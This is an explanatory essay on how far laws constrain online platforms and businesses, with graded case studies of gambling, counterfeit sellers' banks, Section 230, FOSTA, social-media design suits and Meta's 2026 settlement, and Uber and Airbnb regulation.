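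PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, was listed in London and earned most of its revenue from Americans. It stopped taking their bets on October 13, 2006, the day the president signed the act. Payment firms did not have to comply with the blocking rules until June 2010, so blocked payments cannot explain the decision. Fear of prosecution is a better explanation, because in the summer of 2006 US authorities had arrested executives of two other London-listed gambling companies as they passed through American airports.

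The privately owned PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed in the American market and picked up many of the customers. Prosecutors later alleged that they had disguised gambling payments as purchases from fake online shops selling jewellery and golf balls. The act scores only 1 for these two companies over those four and a half years. In April 2011 prosecutors charged both companies' founders and seized their web addresses, and the two sites stopped taking American bets within days. PokerStars settled for $731 million in 2012. Smaller offshore sites continued to serve Americans, and some turned to cryptocurrency.

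McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the effects of pressure on sellers' banks. They studied 40 sales programmes, 25 for drugs and 15 for counterfeit software. The programmes handled the products and payments, and paid commission to independent advertisers who brought in customers through spam and manipulated search results.

When a customer pays by card, the money goes to the seller's merchant account at a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa. Over about two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders with Visa cards, and 429 went through. Records from the card issuers identified the seller's bank and merchant account for each purchase. The sellers used only 30 banks, many in countries such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius. A seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank can take weeks, and the old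 bank may keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had withheld to cover refunds and fines.

Brand owners exploited this weakness. They made their own test purchases and sent the evidence to the card network, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained details of about 170 complaints, most from November 2011 onwards. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme, and did the same for accounts that had fallen out of use without a complaint.

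| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove both kinds of seller to new banks, but coincided with more failures only among software sellers. That 38% is just six of 16 accounts. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence, because one large software manufacturer pursued every programme and each new account it opened, while complaints about drugs were less thorough. Messages on sellers' forums support this explanation, including one that announced the closure of all the software programmes. However, a Latvian bank that served several software sellers collapsed in the month the campaign began,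 which complicates the explanation slightly.

The surviving sellers adapted. Over the two years, 14 drug programmes telephoned buyers before processing an order. Some demanded identity documents, which undercover buyers would have had to forge, but this also put off real customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. One drug programme started asking for prescriptions, apparently to catch test buyers. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained, since only a brand's owner could complain about its sale. Drug sellers replaced Viagra with its unbranded equivalent. They also disguised drug sales as other goods, such as groceries or cosmetics. About 90% of drug sales carried the correct category code in 2010, but close to 70% carried a false one by mid-2012. Software sellers who tried PayPal or Bitcoin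 had little success.

In this episode, trademark law scores roughly a 3 for counterfeit software and a 1 for drugs, where most sellers paid more and kept selling. The card networks enforced the brand owners' rights through their contracts with banks, without any court involvement, much as YouTube's Content ID enforces copyright through private agreements.

Cheated customers have had less help from the card networks. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* describes iWorks, a business that prosecutors accused of billing people for things they had not agreed to buy. iWorks ran up about $5 million in network fines in one year and continued trading. A Visa executive testified that Visa had not terminated a merchant in at least 16 years, partly because online merchants could return under new names. The networks acted faster under public scrutiny. In 2004, after a House committee's inquiry, Mastercard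 told Congress that it had made banks remove 370 sites selling illegal drugs. Visa and Mastercard both dropped Pornhub in December 2020, after a *New York Times* exposé about videos of child abuse on the site.

### The threat of prosecution

Section 230 has never protected platforms from federal criminal law, so a platform can face prosecution over content that nobody could sue it for. In 2018 Congress added a further exception for sex trafficking.

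Canadian online pharmacies used Google's search ads to sell prescription drugs to Americans, although shipping the drugs into the United States was generally unlawful. According to the Justice Department, Google knew this by 2003, and its staff helped some of the pharmacies with their ads. After learning in 2009 that it was under criminal investigation, Google began requiring online pharmacies that advertised to Americans to be certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, and it hired an outside company to look for advertisers who evaded the rule.

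In August 2011 Google forfeited $500 million to avoid prosecution. The sum covered its revenue from the pharmacies' advertisements and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so it was larger than Google's own gain. The threat of charges probably mattered more than the money, since the forfeiture was less than 2% of Google's revenue that year and Google had changed its rules about two years before it paid. The law scores 2 because Google still sold advertisements to pharmacies but now checked their credentials. Unlicensed sellers could also find customers elsewhere, and the drug programmes studied in *Priceless* were selling steadily through spam while Google's new rules were in force.

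Possessing or distributing sexual images of children is a crime, so a platform that knows it is storing one has a strong reason to remove it. Since 1998 US law has also required online services to report such material when they learn of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes them to the police. A large platform that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first offence. Platforms don't have to search for the material. If the government forced a company to search, courts might treat the company as a government agent and exclude evidence that it found without a warrant.

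Many large platforms search anyway, by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, more than 30 million of them from Meta. Apple, which had abandoned a plan to scan users' photos in 2022, made 267. The same law applied to both companies, so it doesn't explain why Meta searched so much harder than Apple. The law scores a 2 because it makes companies report what they find.

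In 2024 the number of reports fell to 20.5 million, partly because NCMEC had started to let platforms combine reports about a single viral image. The reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, still about 7 million fewer than in 2023. Most of that drop came from Meta, which had begun to encrypt Messenger chats by default in December 2023. A company that can't read its users' messages seldom learns of anything it must report. Over the same year, reports involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 to 67,000.

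### The cost to lawful businesses and users

Banks treat whole categories of business as risky, whether or not a particular company has broken the law. McCoy and colleagues found that an ordinary shop might pay a processor under 2% of each card sale, while a merchant in a high-risk category such as online pharmacy or pornography might pay 10% or more, if a bank would accept it. *Understanding Financial Crime Risks in E-Commerce* (Moiseienko, 2020) reports that some legitimate entrepreneurs can get banking services only by hiding what their business does, as drug sellers also do.

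The gambling act encourages this caution by protecting payment firms from liability for blocking payments they reasonably believe to be unlawful. Firms also lose little by blocking a lawful payment. When New Jersey licensed online gambling sites in 2013, many banks still refused card payments to them.

A merchant that loses its bank also has no equivalent of the counter-notice that copyright law gives uploaders. Visa and Mastercard cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 without any court finding against it. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, and said payment processors had pressured it.

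Individuals can also be harmed. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to return his email, contacts and photographs.

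## Injury and defamation law: immunity and its narrowing

Prosecutors could charge a platform with helping its users break the law, but for most of the internet's history, people injured by those users had little legal recourse against the platform. Section 230 usually ended their lawsuits before discovery, and so before anyone outside the company learned what it had known. Some claimants eventually avoided the statute by suing over how a platform works rather than what its users post.

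### How Section 230 became so broad

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Under the older law, a newspaper that printed a defamatory letter was liable as a publisher, much as if it had written the letter. A bookshop was a distributor, liable only if it knew or should have known it was selling defamatory material. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared on its forums. Four years later a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it removed offensive posts. These rulings made it safest for an online service to moderate nothing.

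Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 largely to undo the Prodigy ruling. Its main sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another provision protects good-faith decisions to take material down. The text does not mention distributors, so a court could still have held a service liable for a defamatory post it knew about.

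A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had no connection to them. At one point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the advertisement, but more appeared, and Zeran sued the company for acting too slowly. The court held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 bars both. It reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would delete whatever anyone complained about. The later record of copyright's takedown procedure suggests that the court was right about this incentive. But the ruling left Zeran with nobody to sue, because he never found out who had posted the advertisements.

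Other courts followed *Zeran*, and some went further. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court ruled that Yelp could ignore an order to delete reviews. A lawyer had won the order, along with more than $500,000, in a suit against the reviews' author, who did not defend the case. For users' posts, American defamation law scores 0 against platforms, apart from the legal fees of getting cases dismissed.

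Section 230 has never covered everything a platform does. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, which is why copyright needed a separate safe harbour. It also protects a platform only for information that someone else provided, so it is unclear whether it covers AI output. The housing site Roommates.com lost the immunity in 2008 because it made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered listings by the answers. (It won the case four years later, when the same court held that fair-housing law does not govern the choice of a roommate.) In another case, a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude pictures, and a Yahoo employee told her that the company would remove them, but it did not. A court ruled in 2009 that she could sue Yahoo for breaking that promise, though not for publishing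 the profiles.

### Defamation without the immunity

Australia has no equivalent of Section 230. In 2020 the comedian Jordan Shanks posted YouTube videos that accused John Barilaro, then deputy premier of New South Wales, of corruption and mocked his Italian background. Barilaro complained to Google, which left the videos up. He settled with Shanks, but in June 2022 the Federal Court ordered Google to pay him A$715,000. In the United States, Section 230 would have barred his claim against Google but not his claim against Shanks.

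Australian claimants don't always win. Two months after the Barilaro judgment, the High Court held that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it in search results. But in 2021 the same court ruled that news companies count as publishers of the comments strangers leave under their Facebook posts. CNN responded within weeks by blocking Australians from its Facebook page.

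Google's handling of the Barilaro videos, which it kept up and then paid damages over, scores a 1, and CNN's page in Australia scores a 3. Section 230 explains only part of the difference from the United States, because Australian law also makes the defendant prove that a statement is true and has no close equivalent of the First Amendment. Since July 2024, New South Wales and some other parts of Australia have offered platforms a defence similar to copyright's safe harbour if they provide a way to complain and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint.

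### The exception for sex trafficking

Backpage was a classified-advertising site that made most of its money from advertisements for prostitution. Three women sued it, saying that traffickers had sold them through the site while they were minors and that Backpage had designed the site to help traffickers. For example, it did not verify phone numbers, and it stripped identifying data from photographs. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed their claims because it regarded those design choices as part of publishing other people's advertisements. A Senate inquiry then found that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested a child was for sale and running the rest of the advertisement.

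Congress responded with an act usually called FOSTA, which the president signed on April 11, 2018. It lets trafficking victims sue platforms, and lets states prosecute platforms, despite Section 230. The act also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist, another classified-ad site, closed its American personal ads two days after the Senate passed the bill, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The exception scores a 3 for the personal ads, although most people who used them were looking for a date.

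Backpage had been running for about 14 years when federal agents seized it on April 6, five days before the act was signed. Prosecutors relied on older federal laws against money laundering and against promoting prostitution across state lines.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's results in 2021. Prosecutors had charged the new crime once in three years. They told the auditors that the law was still new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges were already working. No court had awarded a victim damages under the new provision, and the only case seeking them had been dismissed. Meanwhile the market had dispersed, with some sites moving their operations abroad, some adopting payment methods that were harder to trace, and more of the advertising shifting to social media and dating apps. The auditors cited a 2019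 FBI document that described a significant drop in the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed, since Backpage had answered its legal requests.

The review covered only three years and one part of the act. Victims could also sue under an older trafficking statute, and several did, but in 2022 a federal appeals court made those suits hard to win. It held in a case against Reddit that a victim must show that the platform itself knowingly took part in or benefited from trafficking, not just that it failed to remove posts. The exception seems to have affected most platforms mainly by giving them a reason to avoid anything related to its subject. They could do that by dropping personal advertisements, which lost them little income.

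### Suing over the design

An argument about design failed for the women who sued Backpage but succeeded five years later in a case about Snapchat, a photo-messaging app with a filter that printed the user's speed on a picture. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin opened the filter shortly before their car hit a tree at 113 miles an hour, killing all three. Their parents alleged that many users wrongly believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that the company knew people were speeding to use the filter.

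In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because their claim rested on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which has nothing to do with publishing. The court reasoned that Snap could have met this duty by removing the filter, without editing or deleting users' posts. It also reasoned that Snap had made the filter itself, so the danger did not come from information that someone else provided. Snap removed the filter the following month, but it also said that hardly anyone used it, so the ruling was only part of the reason.

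A stronger example is Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats. It paired an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her for years. In 2022 an Oregon court let her proceed with her claim that the site was defectively designed because it matched children with adults. Omegle closed in November 2023, which her lawyers said was a term of the settlement, so I rate this example a 3.

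The theory depends on separating the product from the posts, and courts disagree about where one ends and the other begins. In 2019 another federal appeals court rejected a design claim against the dating app Grindr by a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. Judges have also disagreed about recommendation systems. In 2024 an appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect, and revived a suit over the death of a ten-year-old who copied a video the app had shown her. In 2025 an appeals court in Virginia treated Facebook's ranking of posts as ordinary publishing and rejected a suit against the company.

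The states also alleged deception. A company that tells parents its app is safe when its own research shows otherwise is making its own statement, not publishing a user's. In 2024, the federal court in Oakland granted part of Meta's motion to dismiss the states' claims but let much of the consumer-protection case proceed. According to the order, reproduced by FindLaw, the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" about addiction and mental harm fell readily within the states' laws.

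### The Los Angeles and New Mexico cases

The first jury verdict in a young user's case based on this theory came in Los Angeles on March 25, 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her injury. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

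The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and 3,000 awards that size would total $18 billion. The appeal matters far more than the award because it could decide whether the other suits are worth anything. Causation is the obvious weak point in the later cases, because each claimant must show that the app's design caused her illness, and the next jury may be less convinced than KGM's was.

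New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allowed the state to collect civil penalties without proving an injury to any particular child. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The jury set the penalty at $375 million. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, which implies that the jury counted at least 75,000 violations.

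In August the judge added $567 million, of which $420 million is for treating young people and the rest is for prevention, screening and other costs over five years (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). He also ordered changes to the products, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and mandatory warnings (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

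Before the ruling, Meta argued that the state's demands might force it to withdraw from New Mexico. One demand was that it verify with 99% accuracy that its users were at least 13 (Fox Business, *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*). Companies facing an injunction have good reason to make such threats, so this one is weak evidence of what Meta would do. Meta vowed to appeal the August order (Swift and Yuan, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million*). Until an appeals court rules, the $942 million total is the kind of announced figure that misled observers of *Cox*.

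### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 26, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with most of the other states. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day. According to the Daily Journal, she worried that the parental controls could be bypassed and about teenagers whose parents would not or could not supervise them, but she declined to prolong the case "for a tweak".

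News reports gave several different totals, mostly because they were counting different things.

| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $12.2 billion | The guaranteed minimum for the states in the joint settlement |
| $16.68 billion | The maximum that early reports took from the court papers |
| $17.1 to $17.2 billion | The maximum for the joint settlement, often rounded to $17 billion |
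| About $18 billion | The joint settlement plus more than $1 billion for Texas, which made its own agreement |

The minimum comes from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), and the $16.68 billion from Stanciuc's *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn* (2026). The gap between $16.68 billion and $17.1 billion probably covers a different dispute. The settlement also ends the states' claims over Facebook's sharing of user data with firms such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Minnesota gets an extra $8.5 million for those claims. If every state's extra payment is proportional to its share of the main sum, the payments total a little under $500 million, about the size of the gap. The addition of Texas is better documented, as AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged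 Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the two agreements together at about $18 billion.

The counts of states differ for similar reasons. Twenty-nine states had sued together in the federal case, and four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) were trying their claims first. Other states had sued in their own courts. Forty-seven states joined the settlement, and reports of 48 include Texas. Some announcements refer to "51 attorneys general", which adds the District of Columbia and three territories to the 47 states. EFF (2026) also counts Guam, for a total of 52. Only Florida and New Mexico made no agreement.

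Meta owes about $5 billion of the settlement only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks and pay into the same fund, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that they would, since neither company was a party to the case. Meta has a commercial reason to want them to, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise open TikTok.

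The product changes apply to users aged 13 to 17, and also to people who decline to have their age checked.

- They get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting videos of 22 minutes or longer. Only a parent can lift the limit.
- Both apps are closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging.
- The apps send no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year.
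- The apps interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show notices during long sessions.
- Counts of likes are hidden by default, and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery are unavailable.
- They can choose a feed of friends' posts in order of time, and can switch off autoplay.
- Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Meta must also estimate the age of every user in the participating states within a year, remove children under 13, and stop making misleading statements about safety. If rivals accept comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. An independent auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general, and most duties last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Users cannot sue Meta for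 breaking the agreement, but it does not affect suits that individuals and school districts have already brought.

The $17 billion settlement is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta has ten years to pay. Equal instalments would be $1.7 billion a year, or under 1% of annual revenue. The Center for Digital Democracy, a group critical of the settlement, equates a year's payment to about ten days' profit. If Meta can earn 10% a year on its money, the ten payments are worth about $10.4 billion today.

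On paper, New Mexico got much more by going to judgment. It was awarded $942 million, or about $440 per resident, while the joint settlement pays the other states roughly $43 to $60 per resident. But the settling states gave up the chance of a larger award in return for a payment that Meta can no longer challenge on appeal. The four states that had gone to trial were seeking about $200 billion.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national agreement was weaker than his state's order, which directly bans romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. The national agreement is stricter on time limits, allowing two hours a day, while the state's order allows 90 hours a month, or about three a day.

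The money alone would justify a 1. The settlement earns a provisional 2 because Meta also accepted limits it had little commercial reason to adopt on its own, since they reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements. Some of the terms continue what Meta was already doing. It had banned children under 13 for years, had restricted cosmetic filters since 2019, and had introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, about a year after the states sued. The grade is provisional because most of the product changes are not due until late February 2027, six months after the judgment took effect (PPC Land, 2026).

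### The free-speech objection

Critics of design liability argue that it in effect regulates speech. Nobody would scroll for hours through blank posts, they say, so when a jury finds that a feed injured someone, the content must have contributed to the injury. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression that the First Amendment protects. A platform that fears huge damages for keeping people interested may also suppress lawful material, as the judges in *Zeran* feared.

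EFF argues more specifically that the settlement's age checks threaten the anonymity of adults as well as teenagers. The agreement caps how often the checks may mistake a teenager for an adult, at 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17 when an outside supplier provides the method. It sets no cap on mistaking adults for teenagers, and misclassified adults have to appeal. The agreement also lets the states enforce Meta's own rules on content for teenagers. Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion pills, and an attorney general who wanted more such removals could now threaten to go to court. Calvert reports a related complaint that some of these changes would be unconstitutional if a legislature ordered them.

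The usual reply is that a platform can fix a dangerous feature without affecting anyone's speech, as Snap could have done with its speed filter. A ban on notifications at 3 a.m. applies regardless of their content, and courts are more willing to uphold rules of that kind. The First Amendment also does not protect a company that misleads its customers about the safety of its product. Meta also agreed to the terms of its settlement, and a party can give up rights in a settlement that a legislature could not take away.

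That reply works well for like counts, notifications and false assurances about safety. It works less well for a two-hour limit, which also blocks news and schoolwork, and hardly at all for the rules on inappropriate content. Meta's consent settles the constitutional question only for Meta. The teenagers and adults whose access is affected were not parties to the case, and the agreement gives them no way to enforce or contest its terms, except by appealing a wrong guess about their age.

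## Taxi, lodging, employment and sales tax law

Meta bargained with the states only after they had taken it to trial. Uber and Airbnb bargained much earlier, with cities and states whose rules they were already breaking or at least testing. They attracted customers first, then asked for a law permitting the business. This worked with taxi licensing almost everywhere in the United States. Online companies also avoided the rules on short-term rentals and sales tax for years, until legislators changed who had to comply.

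### Changing the law as a business plan

The law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a line of business that it knows will need a change in the law, and makes changing the law a significant part of its business plan. Most corporate lobbying is more defensive. US carmakers, for example, have long lobbied against stricter fuel-efficiency rules, but they did not start out making cars illegally.

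The strategy usually runs in this order:

1. Launch without asking permission. The company argues that whoever wrote the taxi rules could not have had a smartphone app in mind.
2. Grow before regulators can react, even at a loss. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was paying part of the passenger's ride.
3. Enlist the users. An app that books rides can also deliver a petition.
4. Bargain for a new statute, using professional lobbyists as well as the users.

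Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating in 2014. Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him within days. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. The lobbyists then proposed a temporary permit, which the state granted, and the legislature passed a statute in 2015.

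According to Barry and Pollman, whether a company will break a law depends largely on the penalty. If the worst outcome is a fine, the company can pay it, as Uber did for its drivers in Paris. Mobile payment companies were more cautious because running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states, and executives can go to prison for it.

Local law is also easier for a company to resist than national law, because the company can choose which cities to fight and in what order. When Portland, Oregon, refused to admit Uber, the company opened in the surrounding suburbs until the mayor felt surrounded. A company has no such choice under national law, and federal judges, who serve for life, have little reason to care about a petition. Napster lost in federal court despite having millions of users. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television without a licence, also lost there.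 A taxi licence is a form of prior approval, like the FDA's clearance of a medical test, but Uber dealt with hundreds of local authorities, few of which could threaten the whole company.

Barry and Pollman draw mostly on famous companies, and they would probably not have heard of a start-up that a city shut down in its first month. Their account is therefore better evidence of how the strategy works than of how often it succeeds.

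### Who decided what happened to Uber

*Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compares how three rich countries treated Uber. The hardest question in each was whether to allow Uber's cheapest service, in which people without a commercial licence drive their own cars. Uber calls it UberX in the United States and called it UberPop in Europe.

| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on taxi numbers before Uber | In most major cities | Yes, set by cities | None since 1990 |
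| Who decided | City councils and state legislatures | Courts | National government |
| Main objection to Uber | Unfair competition, drivers' employment status | Unfair competition | Unpaid tax |
| Service with unlicensed drivers | Legal almost everywhere | Banned within a year | Withdrawn in 2016 |

German taxi firms opposed Uber nationally, which helps explain the ban there. They had three national associations, and a national taxi-booking service sued for a ban covering the whole country. Thelen points out that American taxi firms were also well organised, with good connections in local politics, but they were organised city by city, so Uber could take them on separately.

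The speed of the German response also mattered. UberPop started in Berlin in April 2014, and a court issued a nationwide injunction that September. Uber had not had time to recruit many drivers, so customers faced long waits and had little reason to defend the service. German law also lets businesses sue a competitor that gains an unfair advantage by breaking the rules, so the taxi firms did not have to wait for an official willing to confront Uber.

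In Sweden, Uber met little resistance at first because the taxi market was already open. That changed when the tax authorities realised that fares went to Uber's company in the Netherlands, which left them with no record of what drivers earned. Cars had to carry taximeters, but Uber drivers typically set them to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however long the trip was. Unions and taxi firms also objected, and Uber gave up UberPop but kept its service with licensed drivers. A government commission then proposed letting apps report fares directly to the tax authorities in place of the meter.

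Thelen's evidence includes 631 newspaper articles about Uber. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles but only 23% of the American ones, where city governments came up most often. Press coverage shows who took part in the argument but not who decided it, and three countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Still, the timing fits her account well. STIAS (2019), a South African research institute, reports that she advised other countries in a lecture to act quickly, because no politician wants to take away a service that people have come to rely on.

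Uber later returned to many German cities by working with licensed private-hire firms. German taxi law therefore scores a 3 for unlicensed drivers, even though Uber now operates there.

American legislators mostly left the old taxi rules in place and wrote a second, lighter set for companies like Uber. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) calls this "challenger capture", because the newcomer got the rules it wanted, whereas in regulatory capture it is usually an established industry that does. Customers and drivers had no organisation of their own, so Uber often represented them to legislators, and it mobilised them only for terms it found acceptable.

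*Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest US cities, found that regulators had approved ride-hailing in 31 of them (77.5%). Taxi interests reduced the extent of that acceptance only somewhat. States could also overrule cities that held out. In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, upheld a rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city. They returned a year later, when the Texas legislature replaced local ride-hailing rules with a state law that did not require fingerprints.

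In most American cities, taxi licensing scores a 1 against Uber. Taxi owners bore most of the cost. The price of a New York City medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 two years later, according to Thelen. New York City scores a 2 because it has always required Uber's drivers to hold a commercial licence. In 2015, Uber defeated the mayor's plan to limit its growth after customers sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, but the city council imposed a cap on new ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

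### Employees or contractors

The working paper *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017) reports that 34 states had passed laws on ride-hailing by August 2016. None of the rules it lists concerned drivers' working conditions. In the United States an employee is entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay and can join a union, while an independent contractor generally has none of these rights. Uber classed its drivers as contractors because they chose their own hours. But it also set the fares and could suspend drivers with low ratings, which is more like what an employer does.

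Drivers found it hard to challenge this together. Collier and colleagues describe how drivers in San Francisco planned a boycott during the 2016 Super Bowl, in which they would switch off their apps. The app raises its prices when drivers are scarce, so drivers could earn more by working through the boycott, and few took part in it.

In 2019 California passed a statute known as AB5, which wrote a stricter test from a recent court ruling into law. A company had to treat a worker as an employee unless it could prove all of the following:

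- It did not control how the worker did the job.
- The work fell outside its usual business.
- The worker ran an independent business of the same kind.

Uber would struggle to prove that driving passengers falls outside its usual business. The statute took effect in January 2020, but Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers. California's attorney general and three cities sued in May, and in August a judge ordered both companies to comply. The companies announced they would suspend service in the state instead, and an appeals court put the order on hold hours before the deadline.

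Meanwhile, the companies had put their own measure, Proposition 22, on the November ballot. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times what their opponents spent, and about 59% of voters approved it. Under Proposition 22, drivers are contractors, but they get at least 120% of the minimum wage for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, not for the time they wait between trips. The legislature can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths majority. California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

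AB5 scores a 1 for its main aim, since Uber never had to treat its drivers as employees. It arguably deserves a weak 2, because the company probably would not have offered the pay guarantee without the threat of something more expensive. Gerstein and Gong (2022), in *The Growing Role of Localities in the United States*, report that many states outside California had also passed laws excluding platform workers from employee protections. Some of these workers have since gained rights without becoming employees. In 2024 Uber and Lyft settled a suit by Massachusetts for $175 million and agreed to minimum pay of $32.50 an hour, and in 2025 California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise as contractors.

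In the United Kingdom, Uber lost on a similar question and changed its practice. British law gives "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed, a minimum wage and paid holiday. A group of drivers claimed that status and won at every stage, from an employment tribunal in 2016 to the Supreme Court in February 2021. Uber's contracts described the drivers as independent businesses, but the court refused to start from the contracts because the legislation exists to protect people who have little say over the terms they sign. It looked instead at how much control Uber had, including over fares and the penalties for drivers who turned down too many trips.

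Within a month of the ruling, Uber announced that its 70,000 or more British drivers would get the minimum wage, holiday pay and a pension. The court had held that the claimants were also working while they waited with the app on, but Uber paid the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepted a trip. The law's score is 2, with that shortfall as a caveat.

Uber had fewer ways to avoid the ruling in Britain. It could not put the ruling to a ballot, and Parliament did not reverse it. American drivers had also signed agreements to arbitrate disputes privately, usually one at a time, which kept many of their claims out of court. British employment law generally prevents a company from using a contract to keep workers out of a tribunal. The middle category probably also made the ruling easier for Uber to accept, since it cost less than treating drivers as employees would have.

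### Short-term rentals in New York City

Since 2011, New York State law has banned renting out a whole apartment for less than 30 days in most apartment buildings. Thousands of Airbnb hosts in New York City did so anyway. The city could fine them, but first it had to find each apartment, and Airbnb's public listings did not give exact addresses. Airbnb kept collecting its fees, so the rule scored at most a 1 for the company.

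New York City's Local Law 18, which the city began enforcing in September 2023, requires hosts to register with the city. A host must live in the home, be there during the stay and take no more than two guests. The larger change was for booking platforms, which may no longer process a payment for a short stay until they have checked the registration against the city's records. They face a penalty of about $1,500 for each unlawful transaction. By late August 2023, the city had received 3,250 applications and approved 257.

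Short-stay listings on Airbnb fell from about 22,000 in August 2023 to just over 3,000 at the start of October, according to Inside Airbnb, which collects data from the site. Many hosts had changed their minimum stay to 30 days, which the law allows, and some moved to sites that are harder to police. But the law scores a 3 for unregistered short stays on Airbnb.

San Francisco had shown earlier that this approach could work. In 2015 Airbnb defeated a ballot measure there to restrict rentals, after an $8.4 million campaign in which, according to Barry and Pollman, volunteers knocked on more than 285,000 doors. The following year the city made platforms responsible for unregistered homes, and when the platforms began removing those homes in January 2018, Airbnb's listings fell by about half. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect platforms from a similar rule in Santa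 Monica, because the rule regulated bookings, which are the platform's own transactions, and not the listings that hosts had written.

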